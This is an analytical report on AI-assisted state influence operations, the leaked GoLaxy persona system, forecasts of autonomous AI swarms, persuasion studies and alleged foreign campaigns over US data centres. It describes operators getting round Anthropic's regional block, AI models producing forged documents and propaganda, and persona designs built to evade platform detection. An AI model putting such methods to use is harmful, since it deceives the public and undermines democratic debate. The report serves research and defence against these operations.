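American and Israeli air strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026. The next day Iran claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, and an AI-generated video showed the ship on fire with jets falling into the sea. Trump publicly accused Iran of using AI to spread disinformation. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) lists many more fakes from the first two weeks, including depictions of captured American soldiers and a satellite image of a damaged base in Bahrain.

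The most recognisable material was a series of videos that showed Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as Lego figures. Explosive Media, the group behind them, said AI allowed it to make a two-minute video in about 24 hours. An AI-generated voice performed the videos' rap songs. The group called itself independent but told the BBC that the Iranian regime was a customer. Tasnim, a news agency controlled by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, republished the videos almost immediately. This shows that the state approved of the videos but not that it ordered them. Recorded Future is uncertain what role the state played in producing the most popular content.

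Iran's diplomats posted AI-generated jokes about Trump under their own names. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, counted nearly a billion views and 22 million likes for their accounts in 50 days, about 30 times the level before the war. This is by far the largest audience in any of these cases.

Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts, found 47 such accounts whose AI-generated videos of American military funerals, frightened soldiers and grieving families drew more than 40 million views in total. It thinks hundreds of these videos came from only two or three prompts, which would suggest one central producer.

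A network called Storm-2035 posed as British and other Western users and posted in favour of Scottish independence, among other causes. Its more elaborate personas had AI-generated faces, while simpler accounts liked and shared their posts. Within 24 hours of the first strikes, the network switched to praising the Iranian regime. This is fairly good evidence of coordination, since real Scottish nationalists would be unlikely to all start supporting Iran at the same time.

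### Government offices that used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations, four of which it tied to governments or state media.

| Who ran it, according to Anthropic | What Claude did | How the material spread | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, forged government documents, staff contracts | Daily broadcasts on Radio Lengo Songo, Telegram channels, local news outlets | Four |
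| Four people producing content for Russian state media | Articles, translations, headlines and captions for television | Sputnik, RIA Novosti, RT and linked Telegram channels | Not rated |
| People working in or for three Iranian propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, manuals, personas, posts in six languages | Iranian messaging platforms, international social media | Three |
| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Briefings, files on politicians and journalists, testimony for the United Nations | About 300 fake influencer accounts, a front human-rights organisation | Three |

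The Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to manage staff as well as to write. Claude drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". It also wrote the criteria the operators used to score employees' articles, then recommended whom to keep and whom to dismiss. Claude refused to name real people as militants. Anthropic thinks the request was meant to make the security forces act against those people. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

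The Iranian users planned a funeral for the Supreme Leader and attributed false claims about the war to American think tanks. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Iran, so they used foreign networks and phone numbers to get access. They repeatedly told Claude where they worked, and Anthropic found public information that confirmed several of the roles they claimed.

Anthropic is inconsistent about whether the testimony in the Emirati case was delivered. In its list of general trends, it mentions ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", which seems to refer to this operation, but in its description of the case it says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. If a speaker read it out, diplomats heard a government's arguments from an apparently independent witness, and the Category Three rating looks too low.

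### American and Israeli operations

In March 2024 Reuters reported that Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to run a secret campaign on Chinese social media. According to former officials, a small team used false identities to spread negative stories about Xi Jinping's government, including claims that party members were hiding money abroad. The CIA declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish what the campaign had achieved. Reuters did not report any use of AI, and the campaign began more than three years before ChatGPT came out.

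An earlier American operation did use AI, but only for pictures. In August 2022 Graphika and Stanford described a group of accounts, some with AI-generated faces, that had promoted American interests in Central Asia and the Middle East for almost five years. Meta later linked the accounts on its platforms to people associated with the US military. The average tweet got less than one like, so American covert accounts were no better at finding an audience than Chinese ones.

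OpenAI reported in May 2024 that STOIC, an Israeli company, had used its models to write articles and comments about the war in Gaza. Accounts posing as Americans and others then posted them. The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid about $2 million for the campaign, which tried to win support from Democratic members of Congress. The ministry denied involvement.

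In October 2025, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published the most detailed account of an Israeli operation, which it called PRISONBREAK. More than 50 fake accounts on X, mostly active from January 2025, encouraged Iranians to overthrow their government. On 23 June 2025, while Israel was bombing Evin Prison in Tehran, one of them posted a video of an explosion at the prison gate. Some news outlets shared the video as real, but Citizen Lab judged it to be AI-generated. Other posts urged people to go to the prison and free the inmates.

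Citizen Lab thinks an Israeli government agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, most likely ran the network. It reached this view mainly by comparing possible explanations, and it did not identify the agency. But the timing is strong evidence, because an outsider would have had to make a convincing video of the attack within minutes. The accounts' advice would have led anyone who followed it into an air strike. They got little organic attention overall, although some posts had tens of thousands of views.

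### More slop or better accounts?

*Cheap Tricks*, a November 2025 paper by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, concluded that AI had made influence operations faster and larger but not more sophisticated, and that they still reached few real people. The paper drew on nine case studies from Russia, China and elsewhere. All the operations had been detected, so the sample probably leaves out the most skilful ones.

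Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, published in 2026, describes nearly the opposite trend in output. The company, an American government contractor, used machine learning to find fake pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It found between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and the number did not rise much over time. The number of posts from these accounts fell by half. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled on the pro-Russian side and doubled on the pro-Chinese side. Pro-Russian accounts now typically used six languages instead of two. The accounts also posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones had a long quiet period each day that resembled a person's sleep.

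The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Graphika looked at whole operations, including websites and video channels, where AI makes bulk production easy. Two Six Technologies counted only posts on X from accounts that lasted. It left out disposable accounts made to push a single story, an obvious use for easily produced AI content.

The accounts that post more slowly and pause as if to sleep are harder to interpret. X may have removed the fastest accounts, which would make the remaining ones look more human even if nobody had changed how they worked. Two Six Technologies says only that the operators are "probably" using AI to improve quality, and they would not need a language model to post images or pause between posts. About 14 percent of the accounts the company labelled as fake were probably not fake, and its method missed about 17 percent of the accounts it was looking for.

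Graphika's later report, *The #Americans - Season 2*, published on 30 October 2026, describes accounts linked to Spamouflage that posed as American voters before the midterm elections. It found little sign of progress since 2024, with the accounts using much the same methods. One used an AI-generated video to criticise democracy. Some typed English with the wide punctuation marks that Chinese keyboards produce, and one both supported and attacked Trump, and also backed the American Communist Party.

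The operators' one useful idea, which did not involve AI, was to take over, or perhaps buy, an account about Philippine culture with more than 200,000 followers. This gave them an existing audience, which accounts for invented American personas usually lack when they start.

Renée DiResta, who worked on the 2023 forecast, rates AI's usefulness more highly. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), she writes that it can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but she leaves open whether they influence public opinion. That seems the most defensible position. AI can produce better translations and pictures than a poorly paid employee with weak English. Whether an operation benefits depends on how much care its staff take, and many seem to take very little.

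There is much less disagreement about reach. Two Six Technologies found that a typical fake account got one reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. The exceptions were about 15 pro-Russian accounts each year with tens of thousands of followers. They averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post, about the same as 50 to 1,100 typical posts combined. Some of those reactions came from other fake accounts, but many were real. The operations that did best elsewhere also already had an audience, through a radio station, an embassy account or someone else's followers. AI can't supply an audience as easily as it can write posts.

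### Why likes and views are a poor guide

Most of these judgements about reach rely on counts of likes, shares and views because outsiders can see them, but these counts are easy to fake. Anthropic describes a platform, linked to a company in Istanbul, that ran about a thousand fake accounts and targeted voters in Malaysia. Its operators could set how many artificial views each politician would receive, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 pro-Chinese YouTube channels, received 120 million views, yet some of its videos had no comments.

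Even genuine views are weak evidence of influence, because a platform may count one when a post appears on someone's screen, whether or not that person reads it. Likes are also weak evidence, because people tend to like what they already believe. CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* examined 19 Bluesky accounts that behaved like known Iranian ones, though it did not claim that Iran ran them. Their most popular theme was division in the West over the war, with posts on it averaging 470 likes. But 61 percent of Americans already disapproved of the war, according to polling that CSIS cites, and about 42 percent of the posts in the sample were other people's posts that the accounts had shared. Many of the likes could therefore have gone to ordinary Americans who would have posted the same thing anyway.

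Low engagement counts can understate an operation's effect. When Chinese operators report a dissident's account until the platform suspends it, they silence the dissident without needing an audience for their own posts. One former official told Reuters that the CIA campaign was partly meant to make Chinese leaders waste effort looking for intruders: "We wanted them chasing ghosts." That could have worked even if ordinary Chinese users ignored every post.

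An influence operation may need only a few readers. Anthropic found that people linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 posts by a real activist and then chat with his contacts in his name. They sent an invented news headline to more than 30 of those contacts. So small an audience would barely register in any count, but each recipient thought the message came from somebody they knew. For those inside Iran, answering honestly could also have been dangerous.

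Fakes can also make people doubt genuine evidence. After AI-generated videos of rallies for the Iranian regime circulated, some people dismissed real photographs of such rallies as AI-generated, including pictures that New York Times photographers took in Tehran. View counts for the fake videos don't measure this effect.

A proper test would compare the opinions of people who saw an operation's posts with those of similar people who did not. Gregory Eady and colleagues tried this for Russia's 2016 campaign, using data on about 1,500 American Twitter users, and published the results in *Nature Communications* in 2023. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and those who saw the most posts were mainly committed Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

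That result is reassuring about large effects on Twitter, but a survey of 1,500 people can easily miss small ones. If half of a population supports a policy, a campaign that shifts support by half a percentage point could decide a close vote. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that shift by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need to survey about 157,000 people who had seen the campaign and as many who had not.

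## GoLaxy and automated personas

Most of the operations described so far used AI to produce material for accounts run by people. GoLaxy, a company in Beijing, promised its backers more ambitious software that would identify influential people abroad, study them and use fake personas to argue with them online. Leaked documents describe in unusual detail what the company wanted to build, but they contain much less evidence that it worked.

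### A leak from Beijing

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, a link to a collection of PDFs in Chinese. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, he first took them for spam, then pasted parts of them into a language model to find out what they were. Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin, was also sceptical at first. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the leaker seems to have been an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions. Goldstein and Benson wrote about the files in the Times that August, and the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) announced the release of nearly 400 pages on 8 September.

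GoLaxy called the newspaper's information "misinformation". It denied building a bot network or psychological profiling tools, doing any work on Hong Kong or elections, or collecting data specifically on American officials. But after the newspaper contacted it, GoLaxy began deleting references to its national security work from its website. Former American officials said that US spy agencies had information confirming its partnerships with Chinese intelligence. The files are therefore probably genuine, though GoLaxy may have exaggerated in them.

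GoLaxy also says it is independent of the government, which is hard to accept. The state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it, and Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, notes that its chairman is deputy director of the academy's Institute of Computing Technology. But it is not a large business. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) gives its valuation in August 2022 as $44.2 million. A sales plan in the files set its security team a target of 42 million yuan (about $6 million) for 2020, when the company had yet to hire three of the team's five salespeople. Schneier (2025), in *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies*, quotes an article on the point that even propaganda tools need marketing and finance, and a company with such targets has an obvious reason to oversell its product.

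### The Smart Propaganda System

The product was called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. In two scripts written for presentations to the academy's leaders, apparently in 2020, GoLaxy's team explained how it should work.

The software collected posts and articles from 8 million sources and sorted them into the day's main political events in places such as Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States. It then looked for the people and organisations behind each event and recorded their habits, political leanings and opinions. Goldstein and Benson describe the results as psychological profiles, but one of the leaked design documents lists follower counts, levels of activity, keywords and topics, which any marketing company might collect.

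To reach these people, GoLaxy needed fake accounts that would last. Its slides on "raising" accounts cover 12 platforms, from Facebook to Reddit. An operator gave each invented person a nationality, a language, a time zone, hobbies and a political leaning, and the software chose activities to match. It treated new accounts differently from old ones and from ones a platform had just unlocked. Ohlberg adds that each persona kept to one device with a stable internet address. This makes it harder for a platform to link the personas, but makes each extra persona more expensive.

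GoPro could continue a text that an operator had started, or reword one draft into several versions with the same meaning. It also looked for disagreements among China's critics. For example, GoLaxy suggested quoting Elon Musk against Western governments because he had praised China's handling of the pandemic. Finally, the system posted, commented and shared in batches, then assessed the response.

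*The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), an essay by Goldstein and Benson reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune, describes personas that appear to hold a conversation and adapt to the other person as it goes on. Goldstein and Benson concede that the documents contain no examples of these conversations. Language models could barely have held one in 2020, but GoLaxy's public platform has since adopted DeepSeek-R1, which could.

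### Whom GoLaxy profiled

GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. All the members named in the files are Republicans, though The New York Times thinks the company probably collected information on Democrats too. GoLaxy also tracked more than 2,000 other American political and public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. The files do not show how detailed these profiles were or what GoLaxy did with them.

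A GoLaxy specification from March 2024 describes a planned monitoring system with a section on that year's American election, covering polls, donations, swing states and the candidates' schedules. The section would show the candidates' promises about China in red and, after the vote, list the order in which world leaders congratulated the winner. An embassy might want the same information, and the plans for this section include no tools for posting content.

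The company collected far more on Taiwan. According to Taipei Times (2026), a leaked database studied by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, held detailed files on 170 politicians, including President William Lai, and information on 75 parties, 13,000 religious groups and nearly 24,000 civic organisations. One project sorted people in the news into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, with at least 1,000 in each group. Another involved at least 100 virtual characters that would speak Mandarin, Taiwanese Hokkien or English.

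The database also contained about 23 million household registration records from "closed sources", roughly enough to cover Taiwan's whole population. This is hard to reconcile with GoLaxy's statement that its products rely mainly on open data. But the company could have obtained the records without stealing them itself, because in October 2022 someone on a hacking forum was offering what they said was the same kind of data on 23 million Taiwanese people.

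### What GoLaxy claimed and what it did

Goldstein and Benson write that GoLaxy used an army of fake profiles to "correct" critics of Hong Kong's 2020 national security law. In one of the scripts, GoLaxy says it picked out more than 3,000 participants and 100 opinion leaders from 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users, then mentions quickly rebutting their errors. Chinese verbs have no tense, so this could describe something the company had done or something its system could do.

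In the other script, the team says it had built "several hundred" humanlike automated accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms. That contradicts the company's later denial of a bot network, though the number of accounts is small. The team also told the academy that its system still fell short of what the state needed. It was asking for more support at the time, so it had reason both to exaggerate its achievements and to emphasize what it lacked.

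The evidence on Taiwan is a weekly report dated 1 December 2023, six weeks before the presidential election. It analyses 634,448 posts and reactions and ends with four recommendations. One is to mobilise an "online army" against the ruling party's claim that the opposition would sell out Taiwan. Goldstein and Benson take "online army" to mean bots, but the Chinese term also covers human commenters. The other three recommendations mostly concern watching events and preparing for a victory by Lai, the ruling party's candidate, who won. The report does not show whether anyone followed the advice.

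In its clearest claim of actual use, GoLaxy said it spread Musk's praise through fake Facebook accounts during the pandemic. The New York Times saw little sign that this made a difference, and could not tell from the files whether GoLaxy had ever used GoPro to write and distribute propaganda automatically. Former American officials said they had seen no GoLaxy operation in the United States.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign three months after the leak became public. Convincing personas would be hard to find, especially since platforms have cut the teams that look for them. Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues discuss this problem in *The GoLaxy Revelations* (2025). But GoLaxy's own files also cast doubt on such a campaign. According to Ohlberg, the company struggled to create personas on Facebook and was short of money, and researchers who examined its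 known accounts found that they were at an early stage. The safest conclusion is that GoLaxy collected a great deal of data, ran some fake accounts and advised Chinese officials. Nobody has shown that its personas held tailored conversations with large numbers of people.

### Developments since the leak

GoLaxy also has many competitors. A 2016 government directive made Chinese officials responsible for responding promptly to public anger online, and universities, courts and hospitals began buying software to monitor it. Even small cities now want their suppliers to cover Western platforms, because Chinese citizens and emigrants use them. Ohlberg found that most systems for posting comments still depend on people, and that fully autonomous ones are largely still being tested.

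Computing power may be another limit. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, examined a second leak, from the censorship company Geedge Networks. Geedge wanted to use language models to predict which citizens would cause trouble, but in 2024 its researchers complained of "GPU limitations" and returned to older methods. Writing replies for a few hundred personas would take far less computing power than modelling a population, so chip controls probably constrain Geedge's plans more than GoLaxy's.

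Other Chinese researchers are testing messages before anyone posts them. In April 2026 Sun Yat-sen University unveiled Huanyu Zhiying, a system with more than 10,000 simulated people from a claimed 18 countries. Homeland Security Newswire's *China Is Building an AI System for Tailoring Its Foreign Propaganda* compares it to a wind tunnel, in which propagandists can see where a message meets resistance and adjust it. The developers based the simulated people partly on surveys of real people, including Australians and Americans. The system will help propagandists only if the simulated foreigners react as real ones would.

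### The forecast of AI swarms

The personas in GoLaxy's plans still had human operators. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) expect human operators to become much less important. The 22 authors include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep their identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little supervision and can work across several platforms.

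Suppose a government wants people in a town to distrust their election officials. One AI agent might join a parents' group and chat about schools for months, while another argues about football. Shortly before the vote, each mentions a problem at a polling station in its own words. The agents track which version gets the most replies and adapt it. Platforms usually catch fake networks because the accounts behave too much alike, so this network would be harder to detect.

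The authors worry mainly about false consensus. When ten neighbours independently report seeing the same thing, their agreement is good evidence that it happened. But if one operator controls all ten accounts, their agreement is worth no more than a single report, and readers can't tell the difference. People also take cues from what others around them seem to believe, so a swarm could change their minds without offering good arguments.

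Evidence supports several parts of this forecast. In a 2025 study in *Science Advances*, Andrea Baronchelli, who co-wrote the article, and two colleagues had groups of up to 200 language-model agents play a naming game in pairs. The agents settled on shared conventions without central direction, and a small committed minority could overturn them. This shows that AI agents can influence each other in a very simple game, but not that they can win over a parents' group. Schroeder and colleagues also cite deepfakes in the 2024 elections and Russia's Pravda network, but neither was a swarm. They say the harms to democracy depend on how platforms and governments behave.

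Critics of such forecasts doubt that supply limits the effect of propaganda. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that people already have far more false content available than they read, and that most pay little attention to it. On this view, another million posts would mostly go unread. Schroeder and colleagues use the lack of detectable effects from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign to illustrate the limits of human operators, who are slow and expensive. But the campaign mostly reached committed partisans, and faster posting would not have changed that.

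A swarm might do better inside communities that trust their members, but getting in would take patience and durable accounts, which GoLaxy found hard to create. The forecast seems plausible about what agents will be able to do, but weaker about how many people they will influence.

The article calls for platforms to run constant, publicly audited checks for coordinated behaviour, regardless of what the posts say. It acknowledges that real grassroots campaigns can also look coordinated.

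### Do machine-made messages persuade?

In controlled experiments, language models can change people's political views, and conversations work better than written messages. The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 people in Britain and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale. A conversation with a model shifted their views 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model. When the researchers combined the most persuasive methods, the average shift was about 16 points, and about 26 among people who had initially disagreed. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

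The models persuaded mainly by supplying many facts and claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. That loss of accuracy would be less of a problem for a propagandist than for an honest campaigner.

Attitudes to candidates seem harder to move than opinions on issues. Before the 2024 election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Even the larger shift is modest, but it is roughly four times the effect earlier researchers measured for political advertisements. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points.

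GoLaxy's pitch depended on tailoring messages, and the evidence that tailoring makes them more persuasive is mixed. In Hackenburg's large study, personalising the conversation increased persuasion by less than a point on average. In an earlier experiment with 8,587 people, Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that GPT-4's tailored messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones. Francesco Salvi and colleagues got a different result in 2025, when 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, its odds of increasing the opponent's agreement were 81 percent higher than a human debater's. Without those facts, its advantage was not statistically significant. Profiles may therefore be more useful to a propagandist for choosing targets than for writing messages.

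In a June 2026 preprint, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donation result is especially interesting because it involved real money, and people may say they agree with something more readily than they pay for it.

### From a conversation to a feed

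These results do not show that fake accounts on social media would have similar effects. Participants in an experiment are usually paid, and they read what the model writes. In Hackenburg's large study, a typical conversation lasted about nine minutes. A fake account has to compete for attention with friends, celebrities and sports news, and most people scroll past a stranger's political post in a second or two.

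If a million people see a network's posts, one in a thousand has a proper conversation with one of its personas, and each conversation shifts an opinion by 10 points, the average shift across the million is 0.01 points. The network could have more effect by approaching undecided voters in a close district, or a few journalists and officials. However, people who reply to strangers about politics often have firm views already.

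In a 2025 study with 10,417 participants, Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with about $100 with ordinary campaign methods. But they found ordinary methods much easier to expand, because few people will volunteer for a long political conversation with a chatbot.

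Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the closest thing to a field test, in an experiment that many people considered unethical. They secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them. Some accounts had false identities, such as a trauma counsellor. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the comments changed users' minds three to six times as often as human comments did. Tailored comments did barely better than generic ones.

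The researchers decided not to publish after the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, so the results were never peer reviewed. The forum's users had also asked to hear opposing arguments. Still, the experiment shows that undisclosed AI personas can persuade people on a real platform if those people are already open to other views.

### American plans for similar tools

The US military has asked for technology much like GoLaxy's. In October 2024 The Intercept reported on a procurement document in which the Joint Special Operations Command said it wanted to generate online personas that looked like unique people but didn't exist. The personas would have photographs, video and sound convincing enough for social media.

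In a later document, which The Intercept published in August 2025, US Special Operations Command went further and sought AI agents with specialised roles that could answer posts, "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce source material to support friendly messages. It also asked for models of whole societies for planners to test their campaigns on, an idea similar to Huanyu Zhiying. A spokesman said such tools would not target the American public.

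China's propagandists use American programmes to justify their own. In one of the leaked proposals, GoLaxy lists four research programmes from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and mentions a social network that the American aid agency secretly set up in Cuba. The Cuban network was real, and the Associated Press exposed it in 2014. But by GoLaxy's own description, two of the DARPA programmes were defensive, one to detect bots and the other to stop automated phishing.

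The American documents are requests to suppliers and do not show that the military has bought or used such a system. They are weaker evidence of use than GoLaxy's claim to have several hundred accounts already running, but they describe much the same product.

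## Foreign campaigns against American data centres

In 2026 OpenAI caught Chinese operators using ChatGPT to write complaints about the data centres that it and its competitors depend on. This was much cruder than the software GoLaxy had planned, which would be able to argue with foreigners about almost any political subject. State media in China, Russia and Iran were also running stories about the harm data centres did. Several polls that year found most Americans opposed to a data centre near their homes, but there is only weak evidence for some people's conclusion that foreign propaganda had helped to turn them against the industry.

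### "Data Center Bandwagon"

OpenAI described two operations in June 2026. It named the first "Data Center Bandwagon" and thinks the operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments. They asked ChatGPT for short English comments and comic strips about the higher price set at a "capacity auction". PJM Interconnection, which runs the power grid in Maryland and all or part of 12 other states, holds these auctions to pay power stations for being available when demand peaks, and customers eventually cover the cost. The operators wanted to blame data centres and AI for the higher price and to say that ordinary families would pay for it. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the results beside links to genuine articles. One of the hashtags, #datacentersuccess, didn't fit the campaign's message.

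*All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), a report by Alethea, an American threat-intelligence company, says the operators made one comic strip look as if a Maryland news outlet had published it. OpenAI describes comics based on a regional paper's reporting but doesn't mention any made to look like a news outlet's work. If Alethea is right, the strip misled readers about its source, even if its claims about bills were accurate.

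The same operators also targeted Chinese dissidents. They asked ChatGPT to insult Li Ying, who posts as "Teacher Li", but it refused to write personal attacks. Posing as Chinese immigrants, including students, mothers and clerks, they also drafted messages to a YouTuber that encouraged a former Chinese police officer living in the United States to talk about America's "dark side". This tactic was cleverer because, if it worked, a real person would deliver the criticism to an existing audience.

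The operators asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that described their plans. They intended to build believable Facebook personas with everyday content, keep backup accounts, pay for advertisements and test which topics and formats worked best.

The reports are good evidence that the campaign was paid work, but OpenAI does not name the company or say which client, if any, ordered the posts about data centres. A provincial government has an obvious reason to pay for attacks on dissidents, but it's less clear why it would care about electricity prices in Maryland. The order could have come from higher up, or the contractor could have picked a popular American grievance to fill a quota. OpenAI says the operators were "testing narratives" against AI infrastructure, which implies a plan, but the published evidence fits a quota about as well.

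Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, goes further and thinks the bot farms' behaviour makes it unlikely that the Communist Party directs them. He has no obvious reason to protect opponents of data centres, since he has argued elsewhere that some environmental complaints about AI are exaggerated.

### "Tech and Tariffs" and the ChatGPT rumour

OpenAI called the second operation "Tech and Tariffs". It thinks the users were likely in China but couldn't establish which institution they worked for. They mostly asked for short comments and cartoons about American trade and technology policy, and told ChatGPT to draw Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* describes one cartoon in which Trump, wearing American flag trousers, swings a mallet labelled "Tech Dominance" at a wall labelled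 "Global Future".

This group covered rare earths, 5G, Israel and the failings of American alliances as well as AI. It also ordered comments in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan. An earlier network had pushed some of the same themes. Graphika's *Tariff Tirade* describes thinly developed fake personas that criticised Trump's tariffs, opposed American troops in Japan and advertised China's visa-free transit policy. Graphika thought their operators were very likely aligned with China's interests.

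OpenAI also linked "Tech and Tariffs" to a rumour about itself. From late 2025, probably fake accounts on X claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI says the claims were entirely false. They were somewhat plausible because in November 2025 OpenAI had disclosed a breach at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, which exposed the names and email addresses of some OpenAI customers, mostly software developers.

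None of the accounts spreading the rumour seems to have posted text written by ChatGPT, so OpenAI couldn't trace them through its own records and relied on their behaviour on X instead. Some reposted a "Tech and Tariffs" post about American intelligence agencies hacking mobile networks. Accounts from both groups also quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other. Every account that quoted it looked fake, was created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

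That is fairly good evidence that one network amplified both messages, but weaker evidence that one client wanted both, because people who run fake accounts can work for several clients at once.

In its discussion of "Tech and Tariffs", OpenAI put the activity in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale. It is not clear that this rating fits the other operation, "Data Center Bandwagon". OpenAI says its operators posted on several platforms, which would put them in Category Two even if nobody reacted. The difference hardly matters in practice, since OpenAI found that most of the posts it identified in the two operations got little or no engagement.

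### The 200 accounts on X

On 27 August 2026, X announced it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. About 200 of them had posted about AI and energy in a way that X said could manipulate a legitimate debate. Tom's Hardware's *X busts 200,000-strong Chinese bot farm* reports that the accounts had names such as Thomas Jackson and Patricia Robinson and shared stories from The Southern Maryland Chronicle. X did not name the operators, explain how it had connected them to China or say how many people had seen the posts.

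The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* describes how Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, searched a Clemson archive of suspended X accounts for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and at least 59 accounts had no engagement. Linvill called the affair a "non-story" and said no real people had seen the posts.

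His search could have missed posts without that hashtag, and a post with no likes may still have had some views. But the accounts he found were nothing like the durable, trustworthy personas the operators described in their work reports.

Linvill considers the accounts in X's announcement very clearly connected to the ones OpenAI had reported in June, and some of X's examples had already appeared in OpenAI's report, so X did not independently discover a second campaign. Its finding still supports OpenAI's, because X can see login patterns and internet addresses that OpenAI can't. But like OpenAI, X has an interest in the subject, because its owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that need data centres.

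In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta asks what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. If most of them were selling cryptocurrency or harassing dissidents, data centres were a tiny part of the farm's work. She recalls that in October 2022 Twitter, as X was then called, gave outside researchers the posts of six networks from China and Iran that had targeted that year's midterm elections. The researchers found that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84 percent, had received no likes. X has published no such data about the 200 accounts, though doing so would be easy and would answer most questions about their reach.

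X's announcement had 3.2 million views by the time The Next Web wrote about Linvill's search, so the announcement reached far more people than could plausibly have seen the campaign. Walker (2026) reported the finding under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, which her article doesn't support. She writes that the opposition is "very real" and cites polls to show it.

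### State media and pages from Bangladesh

Alethea studied a wider range of material from January to June 2026 and counted roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media, or about four a day. The Russian broadcaster RT ran a segment on communities resisting data centres, and the Chinese broadcaster CGTN published a story about soaring American electricity bills. Iranian outlets linked data centres to pollution and to Israeli companies. About 46 Chinese articles, or roughly one every four days, contrasted China's success in building computing capacity with America's failures.

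These numbers are hard to interpret because Alethea doesn't say how many Americans read the state-media stories or how the total compares with coverage of other subjects. Data centres were among the biggest business stories of the year, so any large news organisation would have mentioned them often.

Richards objects that most of Alethea's examples repeat accurate American journalism. Pro-Russian accounts shared thermal images of data centres that appear to come from the American broadcaster PBS. Chinese stories about household bills followed reporting by Reuters, Brookings and the New York Times, and some of the boasting about Chinese AI repackaged a Wall Street Journal article on American construction delays. Richards accepts that the posts and accounts are real, but argues that grouping them with forgeries makes ordinary criticism look suspicious.

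Alethea did not dispute this description. It told Richards that foreign actors often don't invent falsehoods, probably because they have realised they don't need to. On the effect of the material, it replied, "The analysis does not attempt to measure impact. To suggest so would be dishonest."

The company's other writing is less careful. Alethea's *How State Actors and AI Slop Are Amplifying Data Center Revolt* describes local opposition as "hijacked and amplified by foreign state actors into a national narrative". This implies that local disputes would not have become national, or not so quickly, without foreign help. If Alethea never measured the campaigns' impact, it has no evidence for this claim. It also sells services to companies worried about such campaigns.

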